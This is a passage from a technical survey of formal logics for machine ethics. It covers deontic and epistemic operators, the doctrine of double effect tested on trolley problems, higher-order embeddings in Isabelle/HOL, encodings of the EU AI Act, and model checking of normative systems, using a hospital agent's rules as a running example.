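Logicians call this rewriting the standard translation. A University at Buffalo (2003) course sheet lists the axioms of an earlier version, in which R is an equivalence relation. Every world is therefore compatible with itself, so whatever an agent knows is true.

Any predicate or function whose value can differ between worlds now takes a world as an extra argument. With w₀ for the actual world, the three premises about the knife become:

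1. ∀w (R(a, w₀, w) → Killer(owner(knife, w), w))
2. ¬∀w (R(a, w₀, w) → Killer(Moe, w))
3. Moe = owner(knife, w₀)

Line 3 lets us replace owner(knife, w₀) with Moe, but line 1 contains owner(knife, w), which stands for whoever owns the knife in world w. That may not be Moe, so we cannot make the substitution there. We can still infer from lines 1 and 3 that Moe is the killer in the actual world, because w₀ is compatible with itself. If the agent learns that Moe owns the knife, then owner(knife, w) = Moe in every compatible world w, so the agent knows that Moe is the killer.

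Two worlds are enough to show that the premises are consistent. In the actual world, Moe owns the knife and is the killer. In the other, Larry owns the knife and is the killer, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in.

The derivation therefore shows a fault in one encoding, not in first-order logic itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take it as a reason to leave first-order logic, and cite earlier work in which stronger first-order schemes also fail. But the standard translation handles their example correctly, and so does another first-order method that McCarthy later proposed, which treats concepts as objects. Under this method, Pat knows the concept of Mike's telephone number but dials the number itself. An equation stating that two people are the same then implies nothing about the concepts under which someone thinks of them.

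The translation also distinguishes knowing that a safe has a combination from knowing what it is:

∃c ∀w (R(a, w₀, w) → c = combination(safe, w))

This formula requires one number c to be the combination in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Moore points out that an agent without such knowledge may know that dialling the safe's combination would open it and still be unable to open it. The same distinction matters for the hospital's rule. An agent may believe that one of today's callers is an impostor without believing it of any particular caller, and presumably only a belief about a particular caller should stop it from sending a record. An author who uses operators expresses this distinction by putting ∃ inside or outside the belief operator.

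The advantage of operators over the translation is therefore mostly convenience. Formulas are shorter, and a prover can forbid substitution inside an operator without anyone adding world arguments. Both notations still require someone to specify the other worlds, which make knowledge hard to check.

### A calculus of duties and beliefs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord work in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a language that adds operators to the event calculus. The predicates for events and for the conditions they start and end remain first-order. Most of the operators take an agent, a time and a formula:

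| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | Agent a knows at time t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | It is common knowledge at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At t, a has a duty that χ in situation φ |

In the obligation operator, χ must be the performance or non-performance of an action. The other operators accept any formula, including one that contains further operators. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, give the example "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining":

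∃t (t < now ∧ B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t))))

The obligation operator, like Hansson's dyadic operator, includes the situation in which the duty applies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that this blocks the usual paradoxes. They define each operator by rules of inference and reject possible-worlds semantics, including Hansson's ranking of worlds. For example, an agent that knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them, at that time and at all later times. This describes an ideal reasoner that never forgets, which they defend as a reasonable model of organisations and other deliberate agents.

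The hospital's rule about impostors becomes

∀x ∀r ∀t O(agent, t, B(agent, t, holds(impostor(r), t)), ¬happens(action(agent, send(x, r)), t))

or, in words, in any situation where the agent believes that r is an impostor, it has a duty not to send r any record x. Without B, the formula would not cover a genuine doctor whom the agent takes for a fraud.

The English rule does not specify how firmly the agent must believe that someone is an impostor. *Strength Factors* defines five grades of belief. At the second grade, believing a claim is more reasonable than believing its opposite. At the third, "beyond reasonable doubt", believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgement. A cautious hospital would probably choose the second grade for this ban. The grades are still work in progress, but a plain belief predicate does not specify how firm the belief must be.

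The rule that no outsider may learn of a test is harder to express. K(outsider, t, φ) can represent the outsider's knowledge, but that knowledge is a state, and the obligation operator accepts only actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord break this restriction in their main example, where the agent has a duty that two people do not die, so their program may be less strict than the printed grammar.

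A more serious problem comes from the rules about intention. Suppose the agent believes it is in a certain situation, and correctly believes that it has a duty in that situation. The rules then allow the following steps:

1. The agent intends to do its duty.
2. Because it intends this, it later perceives that it has done so.
3. Because it perceives this, it knows it.
4. Because it knows it, it is true.

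An agent that is aware of its duty therefore always fulfils it, so the calculus turns the norm into a hard constraint, and a log entry that shows a knowing breach makes the theory inconsistent. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, acknowledge that the second step ignores agents that fail to carry out their intentions. Researchers have also used dialects of the calculus to formalise akrasia, giving in to a temptation to do wrong. A hospital that wants to record deliberate breaches would have to weaken the first or second step.

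### Double effect and two trolleys

The main test of the calculus is the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. It suits a language with an intention operator because it makes the permissibility of an action depend partly on what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide it into five conditions:

- F1: The action is not forbidden.
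- F2: The net utility of its effects, up to some time horizon, is greater than a positive threshold.
- F3: The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
- F5: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

Their first formalisation covers F1 to F4 but not F5, which requires reasoning about what would happen if things were different. F1 as printed has an extra negation, so it requires that one cannot prove the absence of a prohibition. It was presumably meant to require that one cannot prove a prohibition.

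They tested the conditions on two trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues had used to study human moral judgement. In both, a runaway trolley is heading towards two people, who will die if it hits them. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent has no switch but can push one person in front of the trolley, which stops it and kills that person. The utility function gives −1 for a person being dead and 0 for everything else, and the threshold is 0.5.

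| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the theory | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

Checking F1 and F3 for both problems took 0.57 seconds in total. Both actions satisfy F1, F2 and F3, but only switching satisfies F4, so the program permits switching and not pushing. This agrees with the doctrine and with how most of Hauser's participants judged.

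These results show that a prover can handle formulas of this size quickly, but they are weak evidence that norms need an intention operator. F4 doesn't mention what the agent knows, believes or intends. F3 does, but the researchers gave both agents a duty to save the two people and derived their intentions from it, so both had the same good intention. A stronger test would compare two agents that both pull the switch, one to save the two people and the other to kill the person on the second track. Only F3 could distinguish them, and checking F3 would require access to each agent's intentions.

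### What counts as a means

The verdicts depend on F4, and therefore on how one defines a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove from the theory every formula that mentions a person or thing involved in the bad effect. If the remaining theory implies that the good effect does not happen, the bad effect was a means to it. The death of the person whom the agent pushes counts as a means, because without that person nothing stops the trolley and the two people die. The death of the person on the second track is a side effect, because the switch would save the two people even if that track were empty. The printed formula contains another slip, because it keeps exactly the formulas that the prose definition removes.

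They call the definition "far from perfect" and say it becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same thing. In their example, the first event is hitting a window with a bat and the second is the window breaking. Removing the things involved in the first event also removes the window, so it doesn't break. The definition also removes things by name, so it works only if each thing has one name. For things with several names, they offer a longer version that also removes formulas using any name provably equal to the original.

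The problem of shared objects seems worse than they suggest, because the harm and the benefit often happen to the same person. Suppose surgery cures a patient but leaves a scar. Removing every formula about the patient removes the reason to expect a cure, so in the event calculus it follows that the patient is not cured. The scar therefore counts as a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the operation, so a hospital could not use the definition in this form.

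F4 can also be too strict when the definition works as intended. In another of Hauser's trolley problems, flipping the switch saves people by means of a harm, yet most people consider it permissible. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for such cases, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent doesn't intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their version subsumes Kamm's, but this is hard to reconcile with F4, which rules out harmful means altogether.

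Their paper on counterfactuals supplies the missing F5, which has two parts. The agent must desire to be in a different situation, and must believe that it would not perform the action there. The first part took about 0.8 seconds to prove and the second about 8.4 seconds. The paper counts "if φ were true, ψ would be true" as provable if some subset of the theory is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ.

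This allows too much, as one of the paper's test problems shows. The theory consists of two sentences, "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human." Keeping only the first, one can prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human; keeping only the second, one can prove that he would still be human. For the same reason, an agent could count as believing both that it would refrain in a better situation and that it would not.

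*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) again omits the counterfactual condition, but it makes a better case for belief operators. In its example, a military squad wants to know whether it may destroy a former hospital that terrorists might be using, and its drones and radar give conflicting reports about who is inside. The program records each report as a belief of the device that made it, because the reports would contradict each other if recorded as facts. An adjudicator program then weighs these beliefs to decide whether destroying the building meets the utility condition.

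### Deriving rules from what an agent can rationally believe

Someone has to provide the list of prohibitions that F1 requires. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, use modal operators to derive such rules from the Kantian idea that a reason which justifies an action for one agent justifies it for everyone. They read □S as "the agent is rationally constrained to believe S", meaning that denying S would be irrational, and ◇S as "the agent can rationally believe S". The agent is the human programmer, because they don't think present machines have duties of their own.

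An action plan has the form C(a) ⇒ A(a), where C gives a's reasons and A the action. It passes their generalisation test only if

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

where Poss means "it is physically possible that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that it could still act for these reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone in that position did the same, the shop would lock up its watches and nobody could get away with it, so the plan fails.

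The description of the reasons must be as general as the agent's real reasons. Otherwise, an ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with the boss on time could pass the test by describing the plan so narrowly that the situation would rarely arise.

Hooker and Kim's second principle protects autonomy by forbidding actions that the agent must believe would interfere with other people's plans. They apply it to a system that reminds patients to take their medication. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who base their system on ethicists' intuitions, had assumed that out of respect for autonomy, the system should not tell a supervisor when a patient refuses a drug that would only make them more comfortable. Hooker and Kim reply that telling the supervisor does not interfere with the patient's plans, because wanting the supervisor not to know is a preference and not a plan. If telling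 the supervisor would make the patient lose some privileges they plan to use, the principle requires the patient's informed consent beforehand.

The operators clarify the structure of these arguments but do not automate them. Hooker and Kim give no rules of inference for □, and a person still has to judge whether the shop would lock up its watches and what the agent's real reasons are. In the deontic cognitive event calculus, by contrast, a prover can derive a conclusion about belief or intention from the formulas alone. As a next step towards automation, Hooker and Kim propose a simplified test world in which every agent has precisely defined plans.

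Their third principle also goes beyond first-order logic with modal operators. A plan must be one that the agent can rationally believe produces at least as much utility u as any alternative that satisfies the other two principles:

◇∀A′ (u(A(a), C(a)) ≥ u(A′(a), C(a)))

Here A′ ranges over actions, which the notation represents as predicates, so the formula is second-order. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reach a similar limit when they consider whether an agent would satisfy double effect in every situation, because their calculus represents situations as formulas and has no quantifier over formulas.

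## What does higher-order logic add?

The hospital's sixth rule requires the agent to obey every rule that the ethics board issues, including rules that the board has not written yet. Formalising it takes a quantifier that ranges over the contents of rules, which neither first-order logic nor Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus has. In higher-order logic, the rule fits on one line:

∀p (Issued(p) → O p)

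In words, for every proposition p, if the board has issued p, then p is obligatory.

### Propositions as functions

The usual form of higher-order logic is the simple type theory that Alonzo Church published in 1940. Every expression has a type, and a function accepts only arguments of the right type. The basic types here are i for possible worlds, e for individual things such as agents and records, and o for the two truth values. All other types are types of functions:

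| Type | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| i → o | Functions from worlds to truth values | Propositions, such as "record 17 leaks" |
| e → (i → o) | Functions from things to propositions | Properties, such as "is an impostor" |
| (i → o) → (i → o) | Functions from propositions to propositions | "Not", O and Issued |

A quantifier can range over any of these types. The notation λw. s stands for the function that takes w to s, so one can write a function without naming it.

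Types block the paradox that arises from defining a property that applies to exactly those properties that do not apply to themselves, and then asking whether it applies to itself. In type theory, a property never has the right type to be its own argument, so nobody can write the question down. Montague's contradiction doesn't arise either, because p stands for a proposition rather than the name of a sentence.

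Suppose the board issues a new rule that the agent must delete its transcripts every month, and let d be the proposition that it does. Then O d follows from Issued(d) and the sixth rule, with d in place of p, so nobody has to edit the rulebook.

A first-order version would have to treat propositions as objects and use a predicate to connect them to worlds:

∀p (Issued(p) → ∀w (R(w₀, w) → Holds(p, w)))

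Here w₀ is the actual world, and R(w₀, w) means that w is one of the ideal alternatives to w₀. The formula doesn't connect the object d with deleting transcripts, so the theory needs a further axiom stating in which worlds d holds. To cover rules that nobody has written yet, it needs an object for every formula φ that could express such a rule, and therefore infinitely many axioms of the form ∃p ∀w (Holds(p, w) ↔ φ(w)). In type theory, λw. φ(w) is itself a proposition, so it needs no such axiom.

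The position of O matters. The formula O ∀p (Issued(p) → p) looks similar, but it concerns the rules that the board issues in ideal worlds. If the board responds to a leak with an emergency rule, and no ideal world contains a leak or that rule, the formula gives the agent no duty to follow the rule.

The one-line rule also covers only unconditional duties. For example, the board might decide that if an agent loses a device, it must report the loss. If someone encodes that whole conditional as p, the resulting duty already follows from any ban on losing devices. A conditional rule needs a two-argument predicate, as in ∀p ∀q (Issued(p, q) → O(q | p)), and permissions need a separate formula.

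A subtler limitation is that two rules true in the same worlds are the same proposition. A board that issues "notify the patient" has therefore also issued every logically equivalent instruction, including the long one that seemed to offer publication as an option.

### Standard deontic logic in six lines

Moore's translation turned each formula about knowledge into a first-order formula about worlds. Higher-order logic can contain a translation of this kind as a list of definitions, and logicians call the result a shallow semantic embedding. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, use embeddings to run many deontic logics in one program. For standard deontic logic, one takes a relation R between worlds and lets each deontic formula abbreviate a function from worlds to truth values:

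| Deontic logic | Higher-order logic |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | λw. ¬φ(w) |
| φ ∧ ψ | λw. (φ(w) ∧ ψ(w)) |
| φ → ψ | λw. (φ(w) → ψ(w)) |
| O φ | λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → φ(v)) |
| ∀p Φ(p) | λw. ∀p Φ(p)(w) |
| φ is valid | ∀w φ(w) |

The symbols on the left belong to deontic logic, and those on the right belong to the host logic. The embedding also needs one postulate, that every world has at least one ideal alternative: ∀w ∃v R(w, v).

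For example, let s be the proposition that the agent sends record 17 outside the care team. Replacing the symbols in O¬s with their definitions gives λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → ¬s(v)). This function is true of the actual world if the agent doesn't leak the record in any ideal alternative. The proof assistant makes these replacements, so a user can type deontic formulas without seeing the worlds.

Suppose the sixth rule is true in the actual world w₀ and the ethics board has issued both p and its opposite.

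1. Issued(p)(w₀) and Issued(¬p)(w₀) (supposition)
2. (O p)(w₀) and (O¬p)(w₀) (from 1 and the sixth rule, used once for p and once for ¬p)
3. ∀v (R(w₀, v) → p(v)) and ∀v (R(w₀, v) → ¬p(v)) (from 2, by the definitions of O and ¬)
4. R(w₀, v) for some world v (postulate)
5. p(v) and ¬p(v) (from 3 and 4), which is a contradiction

The sixth rule therefore implies that the board never issues a rule and its opposite. Lines 2 to 5 also prove axiom D. The theorem is a warning for the hospital, since a board can contradict itself by mistake. A hospital that expects this should choose one of the weaker logics that tolerate conflicting duties.

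### Changing the logic

Choosing another operator means changing a definition. Åqvist's system, which ranks worlds from better to worse, needs a relation B(w, v) for "w is at least as good as v" and this definition:

O(ψ | φ) = λx. ∀w ((φ(w) ∧ ∀v (φ(v) → B(w, v))) → ψ(w))

In words, ψ is true in every world that is best among the worlds where φ is true. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines of code.

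One also has to show that the definitions capture the intended logic. An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Benzmüller and colleagues report proofs of faithfulness for standard deontic logic, Åqvist's system and the system of Carmo and Jones. Input/output logic is harder to embed because its norms have no truth values. In 2019 the group had only first experiments with two of its operations.

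These faithfulness proofs were mostly done on paper. More recent work does them inside the proof assistant by adding a deep embedding alongside the shallow one. In a deep embedding, formulas are data that a program can take apart. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) compares the two approaches for propositional modal logic and conjectures that the leanest shallow embeddings are better for some reasoning tasks. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) extends the automated faithfulness proofs to first-order modal logic. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) lists extending them to higher-order modal logic as a high priority for future work.

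A deep embedding could also distinguish rules that differ only in wording. If Issued applied to formulas as data, "notify the patient" and its longer equivalent would be different rules. The author would then have to define when a formula is true in a world, which is possible without contradiction as long as the formulas can't refer to their own truth.

*Many Logics, One Methodology* also warns about conventions in the host logic that users may not notice. Some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0, which makes proofs easier to automate. A similar convention could affect a norm. If a hospital requires an agent to send at least 95% of its notices on time, an agent with no notices to send would score 0/0 = 0 and fail.

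### LogiKEy and its tools

Benzmüller and colleagues call their approach LogiKEy, short for Logic and Knowledge Engineering Framework and Methodology. It has three layers on top of higher-order logic:

- Logics, and combinations of logics
- Ethical and legal theories written in those logics
- Applications, such as a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out

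A problem in a higher layer can lead the author to change a lower one. For example, if a data protection law becomes inconsistent when formalized in one deontic logic, the author can import a different logic and adapt the formulas.

Most of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a person writes definitions and theorems and the program checks every step of the proofs. Two tools inside Isabelle automate much of the search for proofs and counterexamples. Sledgehammer sends a conjecture to several automatic provers and turns any proof they find into one that Isabelle can check. Nitpick looks for a finite model in which the assumptions are true and the conjecture is false. It can also look for a model of the assumptions alone, and finding one shows that they are consistent.

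Benzmüller and colleagues demonstrate the tools on a small example from the GDPR. Companies ought to process personal data lawfully, and if they process it unlawfully, they ought to erase it. A separate agreement requires a company to keep lawfully processed data. In the example, a company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

The rules produce Chisholm's paradox in standard deontic logic. Nitpick found no model of them, an automatic prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds, and Sledgehammer proved that somebody ought to kill Mary, whom the rules do not mention. In Åqvist's system, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a countermodel to the claim that somebody ought to kill Mary.

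This shows that changing the logic removed the contradiction, but not that the new version gives useful advice. Benzmüller and colleagues also asked in standard deontic logic whether the company should erase Peter's data and whether it should keep them, but they don't repeat these questions in Åqvist's system. In that system, as with the hospital's notice after a leak, the duty to erase is only conditional, and the printed axioms imply an unconditional duty not to erase the data. So a compliance program would have to include the known facts in the condition of each question.

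The tools can also test a logic itself. One candidate axiom for Åqvist's system is that if q is obligatory given p, and ¬r is not obligatory given p, then q is obligatory given p and r together. Isabelle confirmed that the axiom holds whenever "at least as good as" is transitive, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the converse. Higher-order logic can express "for all propositions", but the printed test of the converse omits these quantifiers, so it assumes the axiom only for one particular p, q and r. The converse still fails when the axiom is assumed for all propositions. A countermodel has two worlds, each at least as good as the other but neither at least as good as itself. The relation is not transitive, but no set of worlds has a best member, so every conditional duty holds trivially and so does the axiom.

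### Gewirth's argument for rights

A larger LogiKEy case study concerns the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, an ethical theory that resembles the golden rule. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of inconsistency, accept that all such agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The principle has also attracted interest as a possible way to limit the harm from artificial general intelligence. In outline, the argument is:

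1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good from my point of view.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent that acts for purposes.

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle. The third step requires a higher-order quantifier:

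∀P ∀a NeedsForPurpose(a, FWB, P)

Here a ranges over agents, P over purposes, and FWB is the property of having freedom and well-being. The definition of a right also takes a property φ as an argument. An agent a has a right to φ if it ought to be that nobody interferes with a's having φ.

The encoding combines Carmo and Jones's deontic logic with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now". In Kaplan's logic, a sentence such as "I am here now" is true whenever anyone utters it but is not a necessary truth. Gewirth held that agents cannot coherently deny the principle. The mechanised proof supports this claim only under Kaplan's notion of validity, meaning that the conclusion is true from the standpoint of every agent that utters it.

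Isabelle verified the derivation from the premises to the conclusion. *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2020) reports that the automatic provers also helped uncover hidden issues in Gewirth's argument. Benzmüller and colleagues describe these issues as minor and say the work fixed them.

The proof doesn't show that the premises are true, and philosophers have long disputed the step from "this is good for me" to "others must not interfere with it". In the printed proof, that step relies on an obligation that my freedom and well-being exist, and the operator for this obligation doesn't specify whose duty it is. A critic who thinks that my needs give reasons only to me would probably reject that obligation. The mechanised proof therefore seems more useful for locating the disagreement than for settling it.

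### The EU's AI Act

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) examines which kinds of logical operator the EU's main law on AI would require. It identifies obligations, prohibitions, permissions, contrary-to-duty obligations, duties of particular agents, beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms. A single sentence of the Act often combines several. For instance, Article 20 requires providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This is a duty of a particular agent that depends on a belief about a breach.

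The study does not count how often each kind occurs. However, it grew out of a master's thesis, Lawniczak's *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), which lists the kinds found in each of 16 titles and chapters of the 2021 draft of the Act. Adding up the entries gives a rough measure:

| Kind of expression | Parts of the draft, out of 16 | Encoded? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of particular agents | 16 | Partly |
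| Time | 9 | No |
| Vague terms | 8 | No |
| General obligations, prohibitions and permissions | 6 | Yes |
| Exceptions | 5 | One example, in the thesis |
| Contrary-to-duty obligations | 4 | Selected examples |
| Beliefs and knowledge | 4 | No |

The parts differ greatly in length, so these figures do not measure how many sentences need each operator. They still suggest that a logic that cannot express time or agents would cover little of the Act.

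Lawniczak encoded three of the prohibitions in Article 5. One formula states that if a system uses subliminal techniques, causes harm and has the purpose of distorting behaviour, it ought to be prohibited. Given a system with all these features, four automatic provers proved that it ought to be prohibited. When Lawniczak removed the fact about the system's purpose, Nitpick correctly found a countermodel with one world and one AI system.

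Some of the formulas don't match the law, though, and no prover could have detected the mismatch. The formula about social scoring covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, a condition that probably comes from the 2021 draft. The final text of Article 5, which the study quotes next to the code, has no such condition, so the encoded rule would not prohibit social scoring by a private company. The code also leaves out deceptive techniques that are not subliminal, and the exploitation of people because of their social or economic situation.

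The contrary-to-duty examples use Carmo and Jones's logic. The tools confirmed that the encoded rules were consistent and derived the expected duties after a breach. Here too, the encoding departs from the Act. It makes the Article 20 duty depend on whether the system actually complies, rather than on what the provider has reason to think. In another example, an importer must keep a nonconforming system off the market. The code adds a rule that the importer must not keep a conforming system off the market, which would oblige importers to sell every conforming system. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote on a similar rule that "need not" might be a better reading than "must not".

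A faithful embedding also reproduces the logic's faults. For example, the axioms that Lawniczak and Benzmüller print for an extended version of Carmo and Jones's system permit every step of Kjos-Hanssen's argument about exam grades.

Agency was the hardest part. Lawniczak embedded a logic with time, obligations and an operator for "agent a sees to it that". Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model to confirm that the embedding was consistent. Lawniczak and Benzmüller infer that the logic presumably has only infinite models. The printed conditions prove this, because they require that every world has a later world, that "later" is transitive, and that no world is later than itself. In a finite model, a chain of later and later worlds would eventually repeat a world, which by transitivity would be later than itself. Nitpick searches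 only finite models, so it could not have found a model of this logic.

They also tried adding agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. With a separate obligation operator for each type of agent, contrary-to-duty rules worked, but Nitpick found models with at most two worlds. A single operator that takes the agent as an argument can express duties for more specific groups, but contrary-to-duty rules caused trouble and Nitpick found only models with one world. A one-world model shows that the axioms are consistent, but it can't represent a breach, because a duty in this logic must be possible to fulfil, and if there is only one world, everybody fulfils every duty there.

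### The Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU has since amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The amendment affects the encoded rules in several ways.

Article 5 has two new prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), selling such a system is prohibited if generating the material is its intended purpose, or if this is a reasonably foreseeable outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Using it is prohibited only if the deployer's purpose is to generate the material.

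Lawniczak's code uses one "prohibited" predicate for selling, putting into service and using a system. This was enough for the three original prohibitions, whose conditions were the same for all these acts. But a single predicate cannot represent a system that one company may lawfully sell and another unlawfully uses. The new rules also depend on intentions, on what is foreseeable and on what counts as adequate, so they rely heavily on the kinds of expression that the study did not encode.

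The amendment also postpones many of the duties for high-risk systems that the study uses as examples, including those in Articles 8, 16, 20 and 23. They now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the European Commission to limit some of these duties for certain products if other EU laws give at least equal protection. A formula that imposes these duties on every high-risk system is therefore no longer accurate. An encoding needs dates and a way to add exceptions.

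Researchers have begun to use language models to write such formulas. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) splits laws into short passages and has a model turn each one into rules with exceptions. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) combines language models with LogiKEy embeddings and makes the logic an adjustable setting. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) has AI agents formalise the regulation and people check the results. The human check seems necessary because the errors in the social scoring and importer rules were consistent and passed every test the tools ran.

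### Undecidability and missing proofs

The standard objection to higher-order logic is that it is too expressive for automated reasoning. No algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid and, like second-order logic, it has no complete proof system under its standard semantics.

Leon Henkin's general semantics, published in 1950, makes a complete proof system possible for higher-order logic. In a standard model, the type i → o contains every function from worlds to truth values. In a Henkin model, it may contain fewer, as long as every expression in the language still has a value. There are more Henkin models than standard ones, so fewer formulas are true in all of them, and a proof system can derive exactly those formulas. Any formula a prover derives is also true in every standard model, because every standard model is a Henkin model.

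The sixth rule loses little on this reading, because "every proposition" still covers at least every proposition that some formula can express, and an ethics board can presumably only issue rules that somebody can write down. This reading is close to the first-order version with its infinitely many axioms, except that the logic already includes the axioms.

A countermodel needs more care, because it might be a nonstandard Henkin model. In practice this has not caused problems, because existing model finders return only finite models, and every finite model is standard.

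The logic remains undecidable under Henkin semantics, but Benzmüller and colleagues argue that many practical questions fall into decidable fragments. Formulas of propositional modal logic, for instance, translate into the guarded fragment of first-order logic, where a condition such as R(w, v) restricts every quantifier over worlds. An algorithm can decide validity in this fragment, and Isabelle passes such problems to solvers that handle them well. An algorithm can also decide whether a formula is a theorem of Åqvist's system. The sixth rule lies outside the guarded fragment because it quantifies over propositions, but a hospital can replace it with a finite list once it knows which rules the board has issued.

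Undecidability means that a search can end without an answer. If Sledgehammer finds a proof, the rule being tested follows from the others, and if Nitpick finds a countermodel, it does not. If both run out of time, the user does not learn whether it follows. The proof may be too long to find, or the only countermodels may be infinite, as they had to be in Lawniczak's logic of agency. A Nitpick search that finds no model of a rulebook is also inconclusive, since the rules may be contradictory or may need more worlds than Nitpick tried. In the GDPR example, the provers timed out trying to derive a contradiction in Åqvist's system, but Nitpick found a model, which showed that there was no contradiction.

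## Can a model checker decide what an agent is obliged to do?

A diagram of states and transitions shows what an agent can do, but not what it ought to do. Before a model checker can evaluate an obligation formula, the model must distinguish acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Designers can mark the acceptable states, transitions or choices by hand. They can also give each course of events a numerical value and have a program work out the obligations from those values.

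### Marking states and transitions

In Lomuscio and Sergot's *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, the designer sorts each agent's local states into permitted and forbidden ones. The formula O_a φ is true if φ holds in every state of the system where agent a's local state is permitted.

In *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004) implemented a checker for this logic and tested it on a standard problem about sending one bit over an unreliable channel, with faults added. A later tool, MCMAS, can also check what groups of agents are able to bring about. According to Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, when a compact program describes the model, checking formulas about time, knowledge and obligation is PSPACE-complete, as it is for formulas about branching time alone. Adding group abilities makes the problem EXPTIME-complete, so it can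 take exponential time.

Marking which states are permitted can express the hospital's ban on leaks but not the duty that follows a leak. As in standard deontic logic, the ban alone makes "if there is a leak, the patient receives a notice" obligatory. The obligation operator also covers the same permitted states wherever it is evaluated, so an obligation expressed this way can't begin when the agent breaks a rule.

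Marking transitions solves this problem. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, start from a branching-time logic with the operators "on all paths" and "on some path". They replace these with "obligatory under rulebook η" (O_η) and "permitted under rulebook η" (P_η). A rulebook is a set of forbidden transitions, and O_η φ is true in a state if φ holds on every path from there that avoids them. A small hospital model has three states:

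| From | To | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Allowed |
| Safe | Leaked | Forbidden |
| Leaked | Leaked | Forbidden |
| Leaked | Notified | Allowed |
| Notified | Notified | Allowed |

In the safe state, O_η G ¬leaked is true because the only allowed path stays there forever. In the leaked state, O_η X notified is true because the only allowed transition leads to a state where notified holds. The forbidden transitions remain in the model, so the model can represent the breach as well as both duties.

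The difficulty of model checking depends on the checker's input. *A temporal logic of normative systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009) reports that it ranges from polynomial time, for an explicit model with a known rulebook, to EXPTIME-hard, for a compactly described model with no rulebook given. In the harder case, the checker must determine whether any rulebook would make the formula true. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies a related design problem, in which a security engineer with a limited budget removes transitions to keep users out of an administrative module. Checking whether the engineer can succeed is PSPACE-complete.

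O_η describes what happens if every agent complies. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) point out in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* that some agents in real systems may not comply, so a designer should also check what happens when only some do.

*A unified logical framework* uses models that mark both states and transitions, so that it can cover both ought-to-be and ought-to-do norms. But a transition often combines several agents' acts with chance. If the assistant emails a record and the address is wrong, the mark on the transition does not show how much of the outcome was the assistant's choice.

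### What an agent sees to

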